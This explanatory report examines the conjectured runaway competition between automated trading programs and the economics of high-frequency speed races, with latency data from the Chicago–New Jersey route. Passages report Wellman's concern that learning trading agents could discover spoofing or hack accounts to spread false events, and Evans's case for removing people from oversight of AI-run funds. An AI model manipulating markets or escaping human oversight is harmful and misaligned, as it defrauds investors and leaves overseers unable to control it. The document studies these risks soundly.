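# Runaway competition between automated trading systems: the scenario and the evidence from speed races and flash crashes

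## What is the runaway trading scenario, and who has raised it?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when, where or how to send buy and sell orders. Davey (2017), in *The Financial World of AI*, wrote that such programs handle over half of US stock trading volume. The runaway trading scenario is a conjecture about where competition between these programs could lead. In this scenario, each firm keeps improving its program to react faster and predict prices better than its rivals' programs, and the rivals respond by improving theirs. Over the years, the programs become too fast for people to follow, use more computers, data and money, and base their decisions largely on predictions of one another. In the most far-reaching version, the programs also take over improving themselves, until no person or institution can slow the process, even though nobody intended this and no program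 had any goal beyond profit.

Parts of the scenario are ordinary business on a modern exchange, and other parts are only speculation. The people who have raised it range from a web essayist to a computer scientist who studies market manipulation in simulated markets, and they do not all predict the same thing. Their arguments are easier to judge if you know how an electronic market works.

### The market background

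Most share trading runs through a limit order book, an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. The exchange matches orders by price and, where prices are equal, by time of arrival. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois describes a US share with bids to buy at $31.48, $31.49 and $31.50 and a matching array of offers to sell just above them. Suppose the lowest offers are for 300 shares at $31.51 and 400 shares at $31.52. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer, here one cent. It is a cost to anyone who trades immediately, because a person who buys a share at $31.51 and sells it a second later gets only $31.50 back. An immediate order to buy 500 shares takes all 300 at $31.51 and another 200 at $31.52, which raises the lowest offer by a cent. Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price far. This book is much more liquid for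 someone who wants 100 shares than for someone who wants 5,000.

Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker that buys 100 shares at $31.50 and sells them at $31.51 makes one dollar, so it needs enormous volume. It also needs prices that are never out of date. If news makes the share worth $31.60, the market maker has to cancel its offer to sell 300 shares at $31.51 before anyone takes it. If another trader's order reaches the exchange first, that trader gains nine cents a share, or $27, at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and profit from trading on out-of-date prices is called latency arbitrage.

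Latency is the delay between a market event and the arrival of a trader's order in response. It depends on computing time and distance. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Be grateful for drizzle*, explained that signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which is roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, distance matters even within one metropolitan area. The computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, described a New York trader who splits an order between several exchanges in New Jersey. The first piece arrives at the BATS exchange in Weehawken. High-frequency traders, who hold positions only briefly and depend on reacting within milliseconds or less, see it there and race to the New York Stock Exchange's site in Mahwah and Nasdaq's in Carteret. About 200 millionths of a second can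 decide the race. Wellman called this a latency arms race. In such a race, each firm spends to keep its place relative to its rivals, whether or not the spending benefits the market as a whole.

The programs in these contests differ in how they reach a decision. A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that people have written for each circumstance. The London Review of Books' *How to make money in microseconds* gives an example from statistical arbitrage, which means betting that a usual relation between prices will return after a disturbance. For a time, relative changes in the share prices of Delta and ExxonMobil together roughly matched those of Southwest Airlines. Whenever the relation broke down, traders bet on its return, usually successfully. A programmer can write such a relation in a few lines of code.

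A machine-learned model finds its own patterns in data instead. Investors feed such models data including company accounts, macroeconomic figures, price histories and satellite images, according to the technology magazine Logic. The output is often just a forecast or a score, and people or fixed rules decide what to do with it. An AI trading agent uses learning or reasoning to make the trading decision as well. Some agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a numerical reward such as profit. Others use a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, to weigh news and prices and choose an order.

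The more a program has learned, the less its owner can predict what it will do. In *Monsters in the deep*, a Bank of England speech, Jonathan Hall cited a 2014 finding that researchers could make a neural network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices, through bad luck or malice, could similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell". Simple software can fail badly too. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and Davey's account of the loss involves a faulty deployment but no learning.

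### A stock market that "wakes up"

Tim Tyler's *The Awakening Marketplace*, a short, undated web essay that cites earnings from 2007, asks which practical problem is most likely to produce the first machine superintelligence. Tyler compares a search company that needs ever more intelligent searches, a government that secretly sifts the world's data, and the stock market. In his "super trader" scenario, the market is a network of human and machine traders who together work out how to allocate the world's financial resources. The machine portion grows, and eventually a huge AI, spread over many countries and collectively very intelligent, does most of the allocating.

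Tyler had several reasons for taking this seriously. Money is already a numerical measure of success, so a trading program has a built-in goal. Investing well requires a broad understanding of the world, and traders constantly compete to spot what others have missed. There is also plenty of money to fund the effort. Tyler cited James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007 by trading with computers. Tyler expected intelligent agents to become able to improve themselves, mainly by becoming skilled programmers, but considered this an implementation detail because the programs would still need something to do.

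Tyler was less sure that people would like the result, because money is a poor proxy for what they want. In his example, a superintelligence whose goal was to create wealth might take over the World Bank and print dollars, creating little of value. A goal of accumulating gold would be no better, because strip-mining the planet would leave it worth little to anyone and the price of gold would collapse. Even so, he preferred this route to a governmental or military AI because he thought a distributed technology was less likely to benefit only a tiny minority.

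In his essay, Tyler describes a market of many traders who each pursue their own wealth, but he attributes the printing of dollars and the strip-mining to a single agent with a single goal. He did not explain how competition among the traders would produce such an agent. A market can process information very well as a whole without having a goal of its own, and a runaway of competing programs would look quite different from the rise of a single machine investor.

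Alexander Wissner-Gross (2011), then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Laboratory, gave a talk called *Trading at the Speed of Light* at the Cosmos Club in Washington. According to the host society's minutes, he believed that the first superhuman AI was most likely to emerge from quantitative finance or quantitative advertising. Both industries have a strong financial incentive to model human minds. A perfect advertising system would model individual minds to work out what each consumer prefers, and a perfect financial system would model large groups of people to send capital where demand was about to arise.

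Wissner-Gross argued that finance was paying for a fast communications network around the whole planet because firms must shorten the trip that information makes from the market to their computers and back. He and a colleague had shown in a 2009 paper that a firm trading on two distant exchanges can do better by placing its coordinating server at a calculated point than next to either exchange. He suggested that if this trend continued, computing power would spread across the globe in a system that runs faster than human thought and is physically far larger than any human. He worried that such AIs could decouple from the human economy in a way that harms it, and he listed possible controls modelled on actual or proposed trading rules, including audits of source code, registration of AIs together with their human maintainers, and a central power to record, throttle, tax or cut an AI's connections.

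The minutes contain an argument from incentives but no model of how a trading system would pass from predicting prices to general intelligence. Incentives also existed outside trading, and the most capable general AI systems of the 2020s have come mostly from technology companies and specialised laboratories. On present evidence, the trading half of the forecast was wrong about where such systems would first appear. His observation that finance rewards speed and prediction with no natural upper limit does not depend on that forecast.

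### Pressure to take people out of the loop

Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems are imminent*, described a mechanism that requires no superintelligence. He wrote that most systems behave in ways people have programmed in advance, and that a person makes the decision when something new is needed. This limits novel action to human speed, so competitors have a reason to remove the person when they would gain a great deal by acting sooner. His leading economic example was high-frequency trading, and he also cited last-second bidding in online auctions. The post is partly an excerpt from a paper for the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*.

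Omohundro added that owners can copy an autonomous system cheaply, while a business that depends on people is expensive to replicate. He mentioned a proposal for programs that would rent out storage space or computing time, settle their accounts in bitcoin and hire people online for tasks they could not do. Once one such program makes money, its designer has a strong incentive to run a thousand copies. He expected automated business arms races to follow. Trading was less central to his case than military conflict, where he thought the pressure toward autonomy was strongest because missile defence and cyber warfare leave even less time for deliberation.

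High-frequency trading fits only half of Omohundro's argument. People no longer approve individual trades, because orders cross New Jersey in 200 microseconds. But a program that follows fixed rules at that speed takes no novel action in his sense, and people still choose its strategy, set its limits and can switch it off. The pressure he describes has removed people from execution, but this is little evidence about whether it will also remove them from design and supervision.

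In *AI Corporation*, a set of slides, the AI researcher Owain Evans argues that the crucial question is whether people oversee a company's key decisions, not just whether they are involved in the business. A hedge fund run by an AI might still employ people to find new datasets, supply algorithms and attract investors. Its owners might remove people from oversight because human decisions were reducing profits, since humans are very slow, hold a limited number of facts and coordinate poorly. Evans also argues that a fund would be easy to automate because it can buy its data online, rent its computers and operate without outside customers, and has hardly any physical resources to manage. An AI needs quantities to maximise, preferably numerical ones that are easy to measure and updated often, and the short-term return on an investment meets these conditions.

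### Agents with wider initiative

The most developed version of the scenario comes from Wellman and starts with arbitrage. If a share trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, a program can buy it in the first, sell it in the second and keep the $2 difference. The simplest arbitrage program only watches for such gaps. In a 2016 talk, Wellman ranked the possible behaviour of arbitrage programs by aggressiveness. His scale rises from passive search to widening price gaps by deliberately moving the market, then to trying to create new gaps, for instance by introducing new financial instruments or fragmenting a market on purpose, and finally to malicious subversion of markets. In an example of subversion from Davey's article on Wellman's research, a program might hack accounts to report false events that move prices.

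People already use schemes to move the market on purpose. A spoofer, for example, places orders intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them, so that other traders misread supply or demand. Wellman's slides reproduce a record from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of one such pattern, by a trader named Coscia. He began with a genuine order to buy 17 lots, or contracts, at 115.86. Within a quarter of a second, he added orders to sell 261 lots at slightly higher prices, which made heavy selling seem imminent. Other traders sold him the 17 lots, and he cancelled the 261-lot sell orders about 30 milliseconds later. He then reversed the pattern, offering the 17 lots at 115.88 and placing orders to buy 309 lots to support the price. Once he had sold the 17 lots, he cancelled the buy orders. The whole sequence took 609 milliseconds.

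Wellman worries that a learning program could discover a tactic like this without being told to, because spoofing raises profit and the program learns to raise profit. His group reproduced spoofing in simulated markets to find out when it is profitable and what traces it leaves. There is little evidence from real markets. Wellman told Davey that people outside the industry knew firms could automate manipulation, but not how far they had done so. He said such automation could start an arms race between manipulators and the surveillance systems meant to catch them.

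Wellman and Uday Rajan developed the argument in a journal paper, *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017). It argues that more competent agents will be capable of initiative at wider levels, and that the law needs clearer boundaries before then. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge introduced the paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, and singled out the problem of intention. The official US definition of market manipulation refers to intentional conduct designed to deceive investors. If a program finds a deceptive strategy by trial and error, and its owner neither wrote the strategy nor knew of it, it is unclear whose intention a court should look for. Because the paper is peer-reviewed, it is a more reliable source than the related essay, talks and slides. Its predictions are also the most modest. It treats trading agents as a test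 case for regulating autonomous software, and a runaway is not part of its main claim.

In informal online discussions of AI risk, some people have gone further and proposed algorithmic trading as a central example. The usual example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns the world into paperclips because its designers gave it no other goal, but nobody expects such an accident to happen in a paperclip factory. It may be more useful to look for real applications that are likely to use the most advanced AI and especially prone to go wrong, and trading is a natural candidate. A related idea involves no intelligent agent at all. Bitcoin's rules are simple, but they pay people to design better chips and use more electricity, so the system grows by paying for intelligence from outside. One reply is that the number of bitcoins is capped, and once the cap is reached, miners can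 earn only the fees that users are willing to pay.

### Five claims

None of these writers lays the scenario out as a chain of steps, and the following division is not theirs. For competition between trading programs to run away in the full sense, five things would have to be true:

1. Rivals must keep getting faster. A firm that stands still loses business to one that does not, so no firm can safely stop on its own.
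2. The contest draws in ever more resources, such as computers, energy, data, skilled people and capital, and it does not level off.
3. Programs that model their rivals escalate against one another. Each improvement in prediction by one side provokes a more elaborate or more aggressive strategy on the other.
4. The systems improve themselves, and the gains compound, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.
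5. The result harms people outside the contest, such as savers, companies that need capital, or the public at large.

Omohundro and Wissner-Gross argued for the claim about speed, which has the most direct support in how markets operate. O'Reilly's *Financial Singularity*, a chapter of the book *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, makes the claim about resources most plainly. It argues that some resources help anyone trying to build an "artificial financial intelligence", whatever their other aims, so everyone in the race will compete for them.

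Evidence on the modelling of rivals is mixed. Some programs already detect the traces that another firm's large order leaves in the market and buy the same shares ahead of it, which traders call algo-sniffing. But Goldstein (2026) presented simulations in which AI speculators learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than competition would have allowed. In his essay, Tyler assumes self-improvement without examining what might limit it. He imagined harm to outsiders on a planetary scale, whereas Wellman worries about the kind of abuses that market regulators already prosecute.

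Some of these claims can be true without the others, and the outcome depends on which are true. If firms must keep getting faster and keep spending, but the other claims are false, the result is a costly race that ends when the next gain in speed no longer pays for itself. Escalation between programs that model one another, or self-improvement that compounds, would give firms a reason to continue past that point. The public can be harmed without either. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and no program involved had to be intelligent. Neither a crash nor a costly speed race is therefore much evidence of escalation or self-improvement.

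### Early objections

The online discussion also produced some of the sharpest objections, several of them from people who took the general danger of AI seriously. One is that trading is a poor use for a very powerful agent, because the largest fortunes come from building a company around a product that changes the world, and a program that can only buy and sell can't do that. It would have to become extraordinarily good at predicting the world, well past the point of diminishing returns, before it could plan to bring about such things indirectly through its effect on prices. Evans's slides suggest part of an answer: a hedge fund is much easier to hand over to software than a manufacturer. Trading could then be where autonomous systems first operate at scale, even if they would eventually earn more elsewhere.

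Others doubted the size of the effect. A system that trades well moves money between investors and makes prices somewhat more accurate, and it is hard to see how that alone would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did. The catastrophic version seems to require both a program with nearly unlimited insight and researchers who badly misjudge what they have built. One reply is that a trading company that led the world in AI might always expect to profit from further research done without regard to safety, so its researchers would continue whatever they believed about the risk. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a trading company would lead the world in AI.

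Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson made a more general criticism in the same journal issue as Wellman and Rajan. As Boddington and colleagues summarise it, they argued that many disaster scenarios overlook the human role by imagining a superintelligence that acts in the world almost by magic, without people's cooperation. They were not writing about finance, but their argument also applies to trading programs. A trading program needs an exchange that accepts its orders, a broker or clearing house that backs them, and an owner who pays for its computers. All of these can refuse, but it is less clear whether they would do so in time, since each of them profits from the trading.

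The last objection is that large machine-learned models are too slow for high-frequency trading and would face strong competition at slower speeds. These models take time to compute an answer, while the fastest trading programs run on specialised chips and have to stay simple. In slower trading, large models have enough time, but they compete with professional human investors, who despite their faults are among the better forecasters in the world.

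Dividing the work between two systems meets the objection about computing time. A learning system can work in the background over hours or days, adjusting the fast program's settings and eventually designing a replacement from scratch, while the fast program stays simple enough to act within microseconds. The improvement would then happen in the background process, where people have hours to inspect a new design before it trades. A runaway would therefore require competition to push people out of that process as well.

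## Why do trading firms race for speed if the race makes them no richer?

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the speed race to the way exchanges process orders. In their model, firms keep buying speed until they spend as much on it as it earns them, and ordinary investors bear the full cost through a wider bid-ask spread. No firm can drop out alone, because its rivals would then beat it to every trade.

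In 2010, Spread Networks invested $300 million in a fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, argues that those three milliseconds are worth so much because the continuous limit order book itself creates small riskless profits, each of which goes to whoever arrives first. The time saved can't help anyone judge what a company is worth, since a company publishes its quarterly earnings only about once every 8 billion milliseconds, after the market has closed.

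### What happens when the price jumps

In the model, one stock trades on one exchange, and everyone can see a public signal of its value. The signal occasionally jumps. Investors with no special information arrive at random times, each wanting to buy or sell one unit. Trading firms are always present. They all see the signal at the same moment, use the same equipment, and can always sell what they hold at its true value without cost.

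Budish and his co-authors chose these assumptions to make market making as easy as possible. No trader knows more than another, and holding shares carries no risk. Under these conditions, you might expect competition to push the spread to zero, with firms offering unlimited quantities at the true price.

This doesn't happen, because every jump exposes the market maker's old offer to sniping. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, and at the same instant every other firm sends an order to trade on it. The exchange handles messages one at a time. With N equally fast firms, each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the market maker loses the race with probability (N−1)/N. With five firms, it loses 80% of the time, even though it saw the news as early as anyone.

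A firm whose orders reliably arrived a billionth of a second before everyone else's would win every race. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so a tiny gain in speed can justify a large investment.

### The spread that results

The market maker needs income from investors to cover its losses to snipers. The equilibrium spread follows from a few quantities:

- A is the number of investors who arrive per hour.
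- s is the spread, so each investor pays s/2 more than the true value when buying, or receives s/2 less when selling.
- K is the number of price jumps per hour, and J is the size of a jump.
- N is the number of fast firms, and c is what speed costs each of them per hour.

A jump is worth sniping only if it is larger than s/2, and the winner then gains J − s/2. The total sniping prize per hour is therefore

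V = K × Pr(J > s/2) × E(J − s/2 | J > s/2),

where Pr is the probability that a jump is large enough and E is the average gain from the jumps that are.

Before paying for speed, the market maker earns A × s/2 from investors and loses V × (N−1)/N to snipers. Each sniper wins one race in N and earns V/N. Any firm can take either role, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well. If market making paid better, snipers would switch to it and offer a narrower spread. Setting the two incomes equal gives

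A × s/2 = V × (N−1)/N + V/N = V.

The number of firms cancels out. Investors' payments rise with the spread while the sniping prize falls, so only one spread satisfies the equation. New firms will enter as long as a sniper's income V/N exceeds the cost of speed c, and they stop when V = N × c. Together, the two conditions are

A × s/2 = V = N × c.

What investors pay, what snipers race for and what the firms spend on speed are all the same amount.

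In an invented example, 200 investors an hour each trade a block of 1,000 shares, and the price jumps 100 times an hour, half the time by 0.5 cents and half by 5 cents. The equilibrium half-spread is then one cent, so investors pay $10 a block, or $2,000 an hour. The small jumps aren't worth sniping, but each of the 50 large ones offers 4 cents a share, or $40 a block, which also comes to $2,000 an hour.

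If speed costs each firm $400 an hour, the market has room for five firms. Each hour, the market maker collects $2,000 from investors, loses $1,600 to the four snipers and spends the remaining $400 on speed. Each sniper wins $400 and spends it on speed, so none of the five firms makes a profit.

### Why no firm can stop

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither competed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the speed race as a prisoner's dilemma between two firms. The table below shows one firm's hourly profit in each case, with the same $2,000 prize, the same spread and speed costing $600 an hour.

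| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | $1,000 | $0 |
| Firm buys speed | $1,400 | $400 |

If both firms stay slow, they are equally fast and split the $2,000 prize, earning $1,000 each. If only one buys speed, it takes the whole prize and earns $1,400 after the $600 cost. Buying speed is better whatever the rival does, so both buy it and earn only $400 each. Even that profit would attract a third firm.

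An agreement to stay slow would be worth $600 an hour to each firm, but each could gain $400 an hour by breaking it, and an outsider who had never signed could undermine it too. The agreement would not help investors either. Equally slow firms still race after every jump, so the spread stays the same and the firms keep the money they would have spent on equipment.

*Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2014) opens with an industry joke about two high-frequency traders who meet a lion on safari. One puts on running shoes, and the other objects that nobody can outrun a lion. The first replies that he only has to outrun his companion.

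### Faster equipment, the same prize

Latency does not appear in the equilibrium conditions. Suppose new equipment cuts every firm's reaction time from a millisecond to a microsecond. Jumps are as frequent and as large as before, the exchange still handles one message at a time, and one firm still arrives first, so the prize is still $2,000 an hour. If the new equipment costs each firm $1,000 an hour instead of $400, the market supports two firms instead of five, which together still spend $2,000 an hour.

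The model therefore supports the claim that rivals must keep getting faster, and it has no speed at which firms would stop. But it counts against the claim that the race must use more and more resources, because trading can become a thousand times faster while total spending stays the same.

Budish and colleagues looked for this pattern in the E-mini S&P 500 future, which trades in Chicago, and SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the same index and trades on exchanges around New York. Plotted over a day, an hour or even a minute, the two prices look almost identical. Over 250 milliseconds, though, one price moves a moment before the other. During that moment, a trader can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one.

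From 2005 to 2011, the median length of these gaps fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, or $4 on a futures contract that pays $50 a point. The number of gaps varied widely, mostly with market volatility. Budish and colleagues estimated that the gaps in this one pair were worth about $75 million a year.

In most markets, competition reduces an easy profit. Here it only raised the speed needed to collect one, and Budish described the profits as looking like a "constant" of the market. This is good evidence that speed does not shrink the profits, but weaker evidence for the rest of the model. The price data don't include what the firms spent, so they can't confirm that spending rose until it equalled the profits. The data also cover a single pair and end in 2011.

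Budish lists dozens of other pairs to race over, including gold futures and gold funds, US Treasury notes of different lengths, and currencies and their futures. Even the same fund can briefly have different prices on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. Firms also race to respond to public news. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates, based on races measured in London, that around $5 billion a year is at stake in global equity markets.

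### How much can a race cost?

A simpler model of contests, which economists associate with Gordon Tullock, also puts a ceiling on spending. Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one firm spends x and all of them together spend X, one more dollar raises that firm's expected winnings by V × (X − x)/X². The firm stops where this equals one dollar. Since all the firms are alike, X = nx, and total spending comes to

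X = V × (n−1)/n.

Two firms together spend half the prize, five spend 80% and twenty spend 95%. With a prize of $2,000 an hour, five firms would each spend $320 and keep $80. Adding firms brings total spending closer to the prize but never above it. In the model of Budish and colleagues, firms keep entering until no profit is left, so spending reaches the full prize.

Under Tullock's rule, the winner depends partly on luck, whereas in a pure speed race the fastest firm always wins, however small its lead. Firms in a pure race may together spend more than the prize in a particular round, because each chooses its investment without knowing what the others will choose. But if they judge their chances correctly, their combined spending can't exceed the prize on average, because a firm that expects to lose money can stay out and spend nothing.

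The ceiling can still rise, because the prize can grow. If jumps became twice as frequent in the example above, the half-spread would rise from 1 cent to about 1.67 cents and the prize from $2,000 to about $3,333 an hour. More volatile markets, larger orders or new pairs of related investments could all have such an effect. A runaway would need the prize to grow because firms spend more on winning it, whereas in these cases the extra money comes from outside the race. Firms in the model can only react to price gaps, but programs that deliberately created them, as on the upper steps of Wellman's scale of aggressiveness, could produce something like a runaway.

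Firms can also overestimate their chances. Suppose eight firms compete for $2,000 an hour, and each pays $400 an hour for speed because it expects to win one race in five. Together they spend $3,200 an hour, and if they win equally often, each loses $150 an hour. Overconfidence can keep spending above the ceiling for years if backers continue to cover the losses or new optimists replace the firms that fail.

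The third exception is technology that also pays off outside trading. If each firm can recover half its $400 by using the equipment for something else, its net cost is $200. The market then has room for ten firms, which spend $4,000 in total on a prize of $2,000. Unlike a cable between two exchanges, general-purpose computers and the skills to build learning systems have many other uses. Trading firms that invest in those could spend well beyond what trading alone would justify, and we could no longer use the trading prize to predict how much they will spend.

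### What speed does for investors

Speed does not benefit investors in the model of Budish and colleagues, whose remedy is to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions. Other economists think investors gain something from speed. *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) starts from the fact that trading in the same share is spread over many exchanges. A fast connection helps an investing institution find a good offer among them and so make trades it would otherwise have missed. But the same connection lets its owner see market information before slower traders do. The slower traders then tend to buy just before the price falls and sell just before it rises, which economists call adverse selection.

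An institution deciding whether to buy speed considers its own gain and ignores the losses it will cause others. Biais and colleagues concluded that institutions therefore buy too much speed. They also found that banning fast trading would be worse than letting investors choose between a market that admits fast traders and one that excludes them. The best outcome in their model is a single market with a tax on investment in speed, which makes each buyer account for the harm to others.

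*Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, a set of slides on the same theory by Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2020), shows how such investment can spread. When many traders are already fast, one more can hurt the remaining slow traders more than it hurts the fast ones. The advantage of being fast then grows as more traders buy speed, which gives the rest a stronger reason to follow. For some parameter values, the model has two stable outcomes, one in which nobody is fast and one in which everybody is. A mix of fast and slow traders is unstable, so a small change could tip the whole market toward one of these outcomes.

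This is the closest the theory comes to runaway competition, since each purchase encourages the next. But traders in this model are either fast or slow, so the process stops once everyone is fast. For the race to continue forever, the model would need a new, faster technology each time the market had adopted the last one.

The models so far concern the speed of traders, while Menkveld and Zoican studied the speed of the exchange. Their 2014 draft found that a faster exchange made trading more expensive, though their conclusion later changed. The draft divided high-frequency traders into market makers and "bandits", who snipe out-of-date offers. When the exchange works in shorter steps, fewer ordinary investors arrive in each step, so a bandit is more likely to take a market maker's offer. The market maker widens the spread to compensate.

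The published version of *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2017) includes an effect in the other direction. A faster exchange also lets the market maker update its offers sooner after news, which reduces its risk and allows a narrower spread. Which effect is larger depends on how often news arrives compared with orders from ordinary investors. The formulas in Menkveld and Zoican's conference slides imply that faster exchanges help most when news is frequent and traders dislike risk, because protection against the next piece of news is then worth more. When ordinary orders far outnumber news events, faster exchanges widen the spread.

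Menkveld and Zoican tested the theory on an upgrade of the Nasdaq OMX exchanges in Denmark, Finland and Sweden on 8 February 2010, which cut exchange latency from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25. They reported in the draft that high-frequency market makers' losses to better-informed orders rose by 2.11 basis points (hundredths of a percent), from 0.39 before, and that the spread these market makers charged rose by 32%. The exchanges also began letting firms place their computers next to the exchange's own on the same day, so the test can't separate the effect of a faster exchange from the effect of faster traders.

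Other upgrades had different results. Menkveld and Zoican cite a study of the German stock exchange in which lower latency had no detectable effect on the spread for most shares but narrowed it for the smallest quarter. They also cite a study in which a speed increase at Nasdaq made prices more volatile and left fewer shares on offer but did not change the spread. These cases don't support a general rule about speed and trading costs.

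The evidence for benefits is stronger for the change from human to computer trading. In her survey, Aldridge cites research in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made posted prices more informative. She also cites a finding that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which brings prices closer to what the shares are worth. Frequent trading may also have value because it lets traders respond promptly to news. In a 2017 model by Du and Zhu, when news comes at unpredictable times, the best frequency of trading is far higher than the frequency of news, because traders would otherwise have to wait for the next auction to respond.

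None of this requires a race in microseconds. An exchange could run trades far more often than news arrives and still be slow by the standards of 2011, when the median price gap between the future and the fund lasted 7 milliseconds. Menkveld and Zoican accept that automation made trading cheaper, as it does in most industries, but doubt that making an already automated market faster will cut costs further. They also cite Budish and colleagues, who observed that spreads and the cost of trading large blocks fell during the years when trading became faster, and that both then appeared to level off.

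## How fast has trading become, and what does the speed race cost?

In April 2010, a change in the price of share-index futures in Chicago took at least seven milliseconds to affect share trading in New Jersey. By August 2012, the delay had fallen by about three milliseconds. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013) measured this drop from exchange records and estimated that the new communication links responsible would cost over $500 million to build and run for five years. Light takes 3.93 milliseconds to make the trip, so traders could gain little more speed on this route. They now measure their leads in millionths and even billionths of a second.

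### From Chicago to New Jersey

People in finance have long paid to get news earlier. Around 1850, Paul Reuter used carrier pigeons to bridge a gap in the telegraph line between Berlin and Paris. The Chicago route became valuable because the E-mini future trades in Chicago, the matching SPY fund trades in New Jersey, and prices usually change in Chicago first. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (2022) cites a finding that 88.56% of the price gaps between the two began with a price change in Chicago.

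In 2012, the future traded on a computer in Aurora, Illinois, and Nasdaq's matching engine, the computer that pairs buy and sell orders, was in Carteret, New Jersey. The shortest path between them along the Earth's surface is 1,179 kilometres. Light in a vacuum covers 299.8 kilometres per millisecond, so no message can make the trip in less than

1,179 / 299.8 = 3.93 milliseconds.

A beam sent straight through the Earth would save only another three millionths of a second. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, so even a perfectly straight cable would need about 5.9 milliseconds.

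Real cables take detours, which add to the delay. *Towards a Speed of Light Internet* (2015) gives a round trip of 14.5 milliseconds for the mid-1980s, or 7.25 each way. The best fibre route in early 2010 was no faster. Spread Networks' straighter cable, which opened that August, cut the one-way delay to 6.65 milliseconds. Microwave radio was then faster than the cable, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light and a chain of towers can follow a straighter line. AT&T had already linked the two cities by microwave in 1949 to carry telephone calls and television.

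| Link | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Excess over the 3.93 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Best fibre, early 2010 | 7.25–7.95 | 84–102% |
| Spread Networks cable, August 2010 | 6.65 | 69% |
| Microwave networks, 2012 | 4.2–5.2 | 7–32% |
| Best microwave link thought practical in 2013 | 4.03 | 3% |

The comparison slightly favours the cables, because their times start from a data centre in central Chicago, about 60 kilometres closer to New Jersey than Aurora. The microwave times are estimated from the towers' positions and the likely delay in each radio.

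Laughlin and colleagues checked these estimates against market data. Over 558 trading days, they found each millisecond in which the future's price had changed and counted the offers to buy or sell SPY that traders added or removed at Nasdaq in the 30 milliseconds before and after. On one fairly typical day in February 2012, a price rise in Chicago led traders to remove about 400 SPY shares from the offers to sell and add about 400 to the bids during the seventh millisecond afterward. The first responses came in the seventh and eighth milliseconds in 2010, but in the third and fourth by August 2012. The price information that traders were racing to deliver amounted to about one bit per second, roughly the data rate of Edison's stock ticker.

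### Good planning beat big budgets

The microwave builders kept quiet about their plans, often behind company names such as Thought Transmissions and China Cat Productions. But US law makes anyone who operates such a link disclose where its towers are. From these licences, Laughlin and colleagues reconstructed 15 complete routes, of which they thought up to half a dozen were running by the summer of 2012. A route's delay beyond the light-speed minimum between its two ends is

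extra delay = N × L + D / c,

where N is the number of hops between towers, L is the delay each radio adds, D is the extra distance that the route's bends add, and c is the speed of light. If each radio adds 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), a route under the name Jefferson Microwave, with 20 hops and 9 extra kilometres, loses 200 + 30 = 230 microseconds. SW Networks, with 77 hops and 150 extra kilometres, loses 770 + 500 = 1,270.

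Each hop also costs up to about $250,000 for equipment, surveys, licences and installation, so the slow networks were usually the expensive ones. At that price, the route with the fewest hops would cost $4.5 million and the one with the most would cost $20 million. Many builders seem to have chosen one tower at a time, although planning the whole path at once would have given a much straighter line. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a well-planned network over existing towers could come within 0.1 milliseconds of the limit for $5 million to $8 million.

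A link costing a few million dollars could thus overtake a $300 million cable within about two years of the cable's opening. Building all the microwave networks and running them for five years would cost about $250 million. These figures weaken the idea that each gain in speed must cost more than the last. They also show how quickly a rival's better method can destroy the value of an investment in speed.

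The model of Budish and colleagues predicts that these investments will be as large as the profits at stake. During the 558 days, traders exchanged about 20 billion SPY shares in response to price changes in Chicago. The futures contract's smallest price step corresponds to 2.5 cents on a SPY share, which puts the possible profit at about $500 million. That is close to the cost of the links, but it assumes every share earned the full 2.5 cents. It also comes to roughly $225 million a year, three times what Budish and colleagues estimated for trading between SPY and the same futures contract. The costs and profits are probably of similar size, but these figures can't confirm that they are equal.

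### Inside the data centre and across the oceans

A fast link between cities is of little use if the order then waits in a slow computer, so firms pay exchanges to house their servers in the same building as the matching engine. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) describes this service, called co-location, as one consequence of the light-speed limit. For a time, the Chicago exchange matched orders in Aurora but housed its customers' servers in Chicago, so news bound for a microwave tower in Aurora had to travel into the city and back, which took up to half a millisecond. The exchange ended this detour in January 2012 by moving co-location to Aurora.

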